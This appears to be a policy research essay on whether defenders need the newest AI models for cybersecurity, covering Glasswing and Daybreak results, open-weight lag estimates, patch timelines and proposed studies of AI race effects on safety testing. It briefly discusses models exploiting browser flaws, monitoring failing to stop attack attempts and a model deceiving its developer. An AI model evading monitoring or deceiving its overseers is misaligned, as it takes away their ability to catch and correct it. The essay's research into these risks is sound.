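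Maintainers are more independent judges than firms that Anthropic hired. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanner produced on curl, a common data-transfer tool. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and had yet to assess the other nine. These results cover only one project, but they suggest that the 94% would not hold for unchecked reports.

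VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, called the project's results "a staggering failure" because Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated 217 as the number of flaws fixed through Glasswing. But the ledger covers only Anthropic's own scanning, and it identifies a flaw only after a waiting period, which may explain why it shows fewer fixes than the 629 patches Anthropic reported. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which is unfair because nobody had told maintainers about most of them. Even so, 629 patches for 5,087 reports is a low rate.

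Glasswing's partners report a much larger number, at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from only 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had come out. If each patch repaired one flaw, that is about 7% of the total. Anthropic believes the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. This estimate could be too high if the partners who found the most flaws were also the most willing to answer its survey.

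Anthropic's own figures show how much the later steps matter. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By the same date, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. According to Anthropic, the businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The comparison shows that a weaker model can lead to many more repairs when its users can act on what it finds. It does not show that Opus 4.7 is as useful as Mythos Preview, because the two groups may have had very different flaws.

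### What OpenAI's project has repaired

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, gives approved defenders access to its models and includes a scanning tool called Codex Security. By June 2026 the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically classified over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI does not say how serious these findings were or how many were real flaws, and an automatic check could count a flaw as fixed when someone had deleted the code.

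To spare maintainers the work of checking, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) has engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review every finding before a maintainer sees it, and then help write the patch. In the first round, they worked on 19 open-source projects, found hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches accepted. This approach is a sensible response to the bottleneck, but the number of skilled engineers still limits how many projects the program can cover.

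The same announcement contains one of the few published claims about outcomes. During a safety evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw, and nobody broke into the browser at the contest. If that is why they withdrew, the patch blocked attacks that skilled people had ready. This evidence is more persuasive than a count of flaws, but it concerns a single patch and does not show whether a weaker model would have found the same flaw.

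Another measure of outcomes comes from VulnCheck, which traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two of them. This could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as VulnCheck believes, or that defenders found and repaired the flaws in time. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often attackers use similar flaws that other people discovered.

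### Four to seven months

Early access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers have an equally good model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated how long attackers who rely on open-weight models have to wait for an equally good one. Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It covers two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5,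 released just under seven months earlier in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks.

AISI regards the result on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than short tasks, and it could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked cyber skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also made no special effort to optimize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But both open-weight models matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will make the same jump. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart later found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the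 leading American models. The current lag may therefore be longer than seven months.

The estimate is close to the general gap of about seven months between Chinese and American models, but it covers only cyber skills. It also does not apply to a state that secretly builds a better model or steals one.

### When a lead is long enough

A lead protects people if they install repairs before attackers get an equally capable model. The time to spare is:

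time to spare = lead − time to repair − time to install

Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. By convention in the software industry, people who find a flaw keep it secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. The 45 days are meant to give users time to install the patch, though many take longer. According to SANS, which trains security professionals, SonicWall released a patch in August 2024 for a flaw in its network equipment, and criminals were using the flaw by September. In December, at least 48,933 devices were still exposed.

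The table counts a month as 30 days, so the lead is 120 to 210 days.

| Repair and installation | Total | To spare with a 4-month lead | To spare with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days to repair, 45 to install | 59 days | 61 days | 151 days |
| 90 days to repair, 45 to install | 135 days | −15 days | 75 days |
| 90 days to repair, 120 to install | 210 days | −90 days | 0 days |

Either lead protects users in the first row, but only the longer one does in the second. In the third, users finish installing the patch just as a seven-month lead runs out. The calculation assumes that defenders start searching on the day the better model comes out and report the flaw at once. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws, and each week that a flaw goes unreported reduces the time to spare by a week.

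The two-week average is probably too short as well, because an average like this usually counts only flaws that maintainers have already patched, which leaves out the slowest cases. Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws by 22 May, and by 2 November it knew of 629 patches in total. Even if all 629 fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of the flaws reported by that date would still have had no known patch.

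Some of those reports were wrong, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But maintainers could have patched even half of the genuine flaws only if more than a fifth of the reports were wrong and nearly all the patches were for the oldest reports. These totals include minor flaws, and maintainers may patch serious ones sooner. Still, for much open-source software, a four-month lead seems to end before a patch exists.

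The lead offers less protection after a patch comes out, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. A model too weak to discover the flaw on its own may still be able to exploit it once it is known. So users who delay installing the patch can be in danger long before open-weight models catch up with the frontier.

If open-weight models stay five months behind the frontier however fast it moves, building better models faster gives maintainers more flaws to repair in the same five months. That would weaken the argument that developers must move as fast as possible to protect defenders. Slower releases, or a longer period in which only defenders have a model, would help maintainers more.

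### Defences that need not match the attack

Defenders can also make attacks harder without finding each flaw first. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that strangers could reach unnecessarily. The maintainers of OpenSSH, software for secure remote access, responded by putting about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who had not logged in. This reduces the risk from every undiscovered flaw in that code, however capable the attacker's model is. Requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good activity records also help without relying on a particular patch.

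Biology offers clearer examples of defences that don't require the attackers' abilities. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, when nobody knew what a virus was, and health workers eradicated the disease without being able to make the virus. Vaccine developers need to know what the immune system should recognise, but they don't need to know how to design a more dangerous germ. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in sewage, and masks and clean air protect people from germs that nobody has identified.

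Some of these defences do have to keep up with AI. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software screening DNA orders missed many of them. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The developers had to understand what the design tools could do, but they did not need a better design tool than the attacker's.

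In biology, too, the later steps take most of the time. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, so a better design model could have saved only a few days. American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until that December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

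Defenders against biological attacks may have better technology than an attacker and still fail to protect people. A software company can send the same patch to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate everyone against every possible germ, and sewage testing can detect a germ only after people are infected.

### The strongest case for parity

The best reason to think defenders need the latest models is that abilities can jump suddenly. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In an Anthropic test described by Help Net Security, Mythos Preview turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in two. Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's protections, and nobody has independently repeated the test. Even if the real difference is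 much smaller, a company that had searched its code only with Opus 4.6 might have wrongly believed the code was safe.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said in June that it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. It concluded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools available.

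Defenders may also need good AI during an attack, when there is no time to wait for a patch. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI warns of "threats moving at machine speed". Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Neither company has published evidence that a slightly older model would have failed in such cases.

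Parrack argues instead that even if American and Chinese AI were about equally capable, nine times as much computing power would let the United States run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. He concludes that the United States can slow down and still defend itself, since it wouldn't need a large lead in quality.

Having more defenders can make up for a moderate difference in ability but not for a very large one. If each of nine defenders independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%, which is better than a single attacker with a 50% chance. If each defender has only a 1% chance, the combined chance falls to about 9%. Copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the real advantage of having more defenders would be smaller.

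Attackers can also choose where to concentrate. If ninety AI defenders are spread over a thousand hospitals, each has to cover more than ten, while ten attackers can all work on the same one. The defenders do better if the hospitals share software, because one patch can protect all of them. Parrack's argument is therefore more convincing for widely shared software than for weaknesses in how each organisation configures its systems.

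Even if defenders need the best available model, few of them need to build it. Most of Glasswing's partners got access to Mythos Preview from Anthropic. The parity claim therefore supports having at least one frontier developer that will share its models with defenders before attackers get similar ones. The claim gives other developers less reason to match that developer, unless that developer refuses access or charges more than hospitals and volunteers can pay.

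### What data would settle the question

Companies mostly publish how many flaws their models find. To test the parity claim, researchers would need to know whether a weaker model would have found the same flaws and whether finding them prevented attacks.

| Evidence | Result that supports parity | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Older models search code in which a newer one found serious flaws | A model six months older misses most of them | It finds most of them |
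| Investigations of successful attacks | Most used flaws that defenders had not found | Most used flaws with an available patch, or stolen passwords |
| Break-ins at organisations with and without the newest model | Fewer break-ins with it, even at the same speed of repair | No difference once speed of repair is the same |

AI companies could do the first test now. They would have to use versions of the code from before the patches and make sure that the older model had not seen the flaws in training. They would also have to give each model the same computing budget. Otherwise, a newer model might look better only because somebody searched longer with it.

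Investigations of attacks would give an upper limit on how much parity could help defenders. In an invented example, 70 of 100 break-ins used flaws that already had a patch, 20 used stolen passwords and ten used flaws that no defender had found. If an older model could have found the flaws used in six of those ten, the newest model could have prevented at most four more break-ins by finding flaws. The mix might change as attackers get better models, so investigators would have to repeat the count every few months. They should also record whether the attackers used AI and, if so, which model.

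Researchers could compare organisations by when Anthropic gave them access. The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June got access about two months after the original 50, so a difference-in-differences study could compare changes in break-ins between the two groups during those months. But Anthropic chose the original partners because their software was especially important, which may make them more attractive targets. Serious break-ins are also rare, so there would probably be too few in two months to detect anything but a very large effect. A lottery among qualified applicants to a later programme, with a longer wait for those who lost, would give a fairer comparison.

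Companies should also report what approved defenders do with the models. As with the police equipment, an organisation with access to a capability may use it mainly for something else, or hardly use it at all. The most informative record would give the dates when a model found each serious flaw, when most users had installed the patch, and when the first known attack took place. For now, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a patch, and warns that this does not mean many users have installed it.

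## Designing a study of an AI race claim

Researchers could directly test the claim that a rival's release makes a laboratory shorten its safety testing. So far the evidence comes mostly from insiders and companies' own policies, and neither shows how long testing would have lasted without the rival's release. A study could estimate that by comparing how long laboratories tested models soon after a rival's launch with how long they tested models at quieter times.

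### Setting the rules in advance

The researcher should publish every definition before seeing the data, because otherwise it is easy to keep adjusting the definitions until an effect appears. For example, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures how share prices moved around AI releases by the leading developers and around releases by others. For each group it combines three lengths of time with four statistical adjustments, and it reports all 24 results. But someone who ran 24 independent tests for an effect that did not exist would have a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level, and could publish only that one.

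For the claim about testing, the rules might be:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | A rival releases a model that beats the laboratory's best released model by more than one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Outcome | Days from when testers receive the version meant for release until the public release |
| Models tested after an event | Testing began within 30 days after the event |
| Comparison models | Same laboratory and same 12 months, with no event in the 90 days before testing began |
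| Smallest cut that matters | Seven days |
| Result against the claim | A 95% interval that excludes a cut of seven days or more |

The share-price paper would be a useful start for the list of events, since it gives sources for 29 launches by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. But the researcher can't count every launch, because that would leave almost no launch-free periods for comparison. If four rivals each released four models a year at random times, only about 2% of 90-day periods would pass without a launch. Comparing models from the same 12 months also matters, because automation has been shortening tests while launches have become more frequent.

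These rules group models by when testing began, which a laboratory can't change by hurrying. Suppose two laboratories are each 20 days into a 60-day test when a rival launches. One cuts its test by 20 days and releases its model 20 days after the rival. The other completes its test and releases its model 40 days after the rival. If the researcher instead grouped models by whether they were released within 30 days of the launch, the laboratory that hurried would be in a different group from the one that didn't, which would exaggerate the effect.

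Grouping models by whether a rival launched during testing would cause the opposite problem. Launches would seem to make tests longer, because a longer test is more likely to overlap with one. If launches came at random about once a month, a 10-day test would have a 28% chance of overlapping with one and a 60-day test an 86% chance.

The rules in the table miss any reaction to a launch that happens in the middle of a test. To study such reactions, the researcher could compare the laboratory's planned release date with the actual one. The researcher could also record how many of its planned tests the laboratory completed. If testing got shorter but the laboratory still ran every planned test, the claim would be true but much less worrying.

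Researchers can still look for other patterns, as Fernández Domingos and Han did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, but they need new data to test what they find.

### Forty releases

Suppose the researcher finds 20 releases that came soon after a rival's launch and 20 that did not. Testing times in each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 15 days. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 4.7 days.

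By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). A study meets both standards only if the true difference is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or about 13 days. Detecting a seven-day cut would take 72 releases in each group.

With 40 releases, the possible verdicts look like this:

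| Estimated cut in testing | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 7 to 25 days | Supports the claim |
| 5 days | −4 to 14 days | Undecided |
| −4 days (testing got longer) | −13 to 5 days | Contradicts a cut of seven days or more |

The most likely verdict is "undecided". This study would have only a 31% chance of ruling out a seven-day cut in testing if launches had no effect, and the same chance of finding a significant effect if launches cut testing by seven days. In the second case, any significant estimate would overstate the cut, because an estimate has to exceed about nine days to reach significance. A researcher can work this out before collecting any data, and might sensibly decide not to run the study in this form.

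### Linked launches and leaked plans

The smallest detectable difference is actually larger, because the 40 releases are not independent. One launch by OpenAI can put pressure on four rivals at once. Suppose the 20 releases after a launch follow only five launches, with four releases after each, and testing times after the same launch have a correlation of 0.5. These 20 releases provide only as much information as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent releases. If the other 20 are grouped and correlated in the same way, the smallest detectable difference rises from 13 days to 21.

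Having few laboratories adds to the uncertainty because each may react differently. Mosk (2026) had the same problem in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which studied 13 firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. One of Mosk's solutions was to estimate the effect separately for each firm and then test whether the average of the 13 estimates differed from zero. With five laboratories, this method requires an interval of 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96. If the standard error stayed at 4.7 days, the margin would grow from about 9 days to 13.

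Laboratories may also hear of a rival's launch before the public does. If they start hurrying then, some of the comparison models will already show the effect, and the study will underestimate it. Mosk had a similar difficulty because Glasswing's first partners had been using the model for several weeks before Anthropic announced the project in April 2026, so Mosk used February, not March, as the baseline month. In the testing study, the researcher could drop any comparison model whose testing began in the 30 days before a rival's launch.

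The laboratories' own plans would be the most useful extra data. Much of the variation in testing times has ordinary causes, such as the size of the model, which a laboratory already allows for when it sets a release date. If the researcher measured how far each testing time departed from the plan, the standard deviation might fall from 15 days to 6, and the smallest detectable difference from 13 days to about 5. Laboratories keep these plans secret, but they could give a dated copy to an outside evaluator when testing starts and let researchers see it a year later.

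Adding more laboratories and years would also help, as would looking separately at launches that surprised rivals. The researcher should also repeat the calculation with fake launch dates. If the fake dates also seem to shorten testing, something other than the launches is producing the result.

### Rules that start at different times

Difference-in-differences studies can test whether a rule changes what laboratories do, if some must follow it before others. Mosk's study is a good example, although it examines access to a model rather than a rule. It compares the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the number of software flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed each month rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms.

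Anthropic did not choose the 13 firms at random, so they might have pulled ahead anyway. Mosk found no significant difference in trend in the months before access, and no effect when the analysis treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier. These checks make the result more credible, but the size of the effect depends on the comparison. When Mosk compared the same firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40%. That comparison ended in May, before Anthropic expanded the project, so the lower figure may partly reflect the shorter period.

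Glasswing may also have affected the comparison firms. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. If some of them moved to Chinese products, Glasswing would have increased disclosures by the Chinese firms.

Such reactions would be a bigger problem in a study of AI laboratories, which compete directly. Suppose a rule makes some laboratories test for 10 days longer, and rivals outside the rule respond by testing for 5 days less. Difference-in-differences would give an effect of 15 days, although the rule added only 10 days of testing at the laboratories it covers. The researcher should therefore report the change in each group as well as the difference between them.

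Finding laboratories that start at different times is also hard, since a state law usually applies to all the leading ones at once. Illinois is a partial exception because its audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Laboratories whose annual revenue passes $500 million in later years will start later. There will be few of them, and a company growing that fast may change its testing for other reasons.

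A study that compares countries needs an outcome that can differ between them. A laboratory generally tests a model once for the whole world, so the length of testing is unsuitable, but the delay between a model's American and European releases might work.

### Comparing the stated purpose with the logs

Testing the use claim requires an audit like the one Maryland's records allowed for SWAT teams. Suppose a defence ministry buys access to a frontier model to protect its networks. The auditor uses the dated document that justified the purchase to decide in advance which tasks count as network defence. Two reviewers then independently classify 400 tasks drawn at random from the logs. If 120 (30%) are defensive, the true share across the logs is probably between 25% and 35%.

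The sample is therefore usually large enough, but getting access to the logs is difficult. The ministry, the developer and the cloud company that runs the model may each hold part of the logs, and any of them may leave out the most sensitive tasks. The auditor should check whether the logged usage matches the billed usage, and whether the defensive share of tasks jumped when staff learned of the audit. If the reviewers often disagree, the categories are too vague. For example, finding a software flaw could be preparation for defence or attack.

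A low share wouldn't prove the purchase was a mistake, because stopping one serious attack might justify it. But a low share would contradict a claim that the ministry uses the model mainly for defence.

The same audit could show how much of its computing power an AI company uses for safety. In Gan's model of three racing companies, requiring each to devote 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The model's inputs are guesses, but companies could already report the share they actually use for safety.

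| Study | Data | Who holds them | Main bias | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing after a rival's launch | Testing, release and planned dates | Laboratories and their outside testers | Something else hurries several laboratories at once | Fake launch dates also produce an effect |
| Rule that starts at different times | Testing times or incidents, before and after | Laboratories and regulators | The groups differ, or one reacts to the other | The groups were already diverging before the rule |
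| Purpose against use | Dated justification and logs | Developers, customers and cloud companies | Missing or mislabelled logs | Logs do not match the bills |

### What the disclosure laws will record

State laws will supply some of this data, but not the dates that the study of testing needs most. California's law took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers to publish a report, including the release date, with each new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They don't have to say when testing began or how long it lasted.

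The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same contents, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also requires the summaries to be machine-readable. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
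|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First public totals of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |

The incident reports are exempt from public records laws and the totals will be anonymous, so researchers won't be able to tell which laboratory had an incident or whether a rival had just launched a model. State officials could find this out if they ran the study themselves.

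The Illinois audits may be more informative. Auditors will see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and the reason for it. The law requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer had promised a minimum testing period in its framework, an audit could reveal that it broke the promise because of a rival. The developer must publish the audit within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets. Audits can reveal such departures only if developers make promises specific enough to check.

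Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice must submit a safety report before they release a model, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The report covers their risk analysis, precautions and external evaluations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that signatories must repeat the risk assessment before a significant update. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also request information to check whether a developer complies. It might therefore obtain testing dates that no American state requires, but researchers may never see them because the Commission has to protect companies' confidential information.

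The American rules may also change. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

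AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Legislators could make it much more useful for research by requiring each report to include the date testers received the version meant for release and the release date the laboratory was planning at the time.

### Deciding before the data arrive

Governments and companies often can't wait years for a study. They don't need to meet the 5% standard before they act, because that standard doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that requiring 30 days of testing would cause a loss of 5 units, and would prevent a loss of 20 units if competition makes laboratories rush. The requirement is worthwhile if the chance that competition has this effect is more than 5/20, or 25%. Insiders' accounts and an inconclusive study might together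 justify that much confidence.

People who want to match a rival can use the same reasoning, since they can't wait for proof that the rival will attack. In both cases, more data could change the decision only if reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

If the study's results could support either choice, it makes sense to prefer the one that is easier to reverse and to set a date for reviewing it. A testing rule is easier to reverse than the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the model after people have downloaded it. But a lost lead may also be hard to recover, so the cautious choice is not always the easier one to reverse.

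The decision maker can also introduce a policy in a way that produces evidence. For example, a regulator could randomly choose which releases need an extra two weeks of testing, then compare how many serious faults outsiders later find in each group. Because there are so few laboratories, the regulator would learn more by randomizing individual releases than whole laboratories.

### Catastrophes too rare to count

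None of these designs can directly measure how a policy changes the risk of a catastrophe. If 40 releases cause no catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 7%, because 40 releases at that risk would have about a 5% chance of causing none. Showing that a policy had halved the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would take about 47,000 releases with the policy and as many without it.

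Researchers have to study the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose tests miss a dangerous fault in 20% of the models that have one, 10% of the models with a missed fault attempt a serious attack, and monitoring fails to stop 5% of those attempts. The chance that a faulty model carries out an attack is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If rushed testing doubles the share of missed faults to 40%, the chance rises to 0.2%, provided the other two rates stay the same. Researchers can estimate the first rate by planting faults in models and the last by staging attacks against the monitoring.

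The steps may not stay the same, however, because a laboratory that rushes its tests may also neglect its monitoring. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful, missing 10% of faults and failing to stop 1% of attempts. The rest miss 30% and fail to stop 9%. The averages are still 20% and 5%, which multiply to 1%. But multiplying within each group first gives 0.1% and 2.7%, which average 1.4%. Multiplying the averages understates the danger, so researchers should measure all the steps at the same laboratories.

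Improving one step also may not reduce the final harm. Mosk found that the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds for Glasswing firms relative to Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 2 of 100 flaws one year and 2 of 200 the next, the share halves while users face just as many exploited flaws. Mosk's result is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks.

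Near misses can show which steps are failing. NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. The state AI laws will capture few near misses because they define a critical incident narrowly. For example, a cyberattack by an out-of-control model would generally not count if it injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

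Even with good data on every step, somebody still has to judge how likely a serious attack is to become a catastrophe. A researcher should state that judgement separately, so that readers can replace it with their own.

### Judging someone else's study

- Did the researchers say in advance which result would count against the claim?
- What do they use to represent what would otherwise have happened, and could the same event have changed that too?
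- How many independent laboratories, launches or countries does the result depend on?
- What is the smallest effect they could have detected? If it is larger than the smallest effect that matters, finding "no effect" means little.
- Which records are missing, and why? Police inventories, for example, left out equipment that departments had returned.
- Does the result survive other reasonable definitions? The link between arms races and war shrank greatly when researchers changed how they counted both.
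- Does the outcome measure harm, or only an earlier step such as days of testing?
- Do the conclusions go beyond the claim that the researchers tested? Evidence that rivals make a laboratory rush doesn't show whether matching them is worth the risk.
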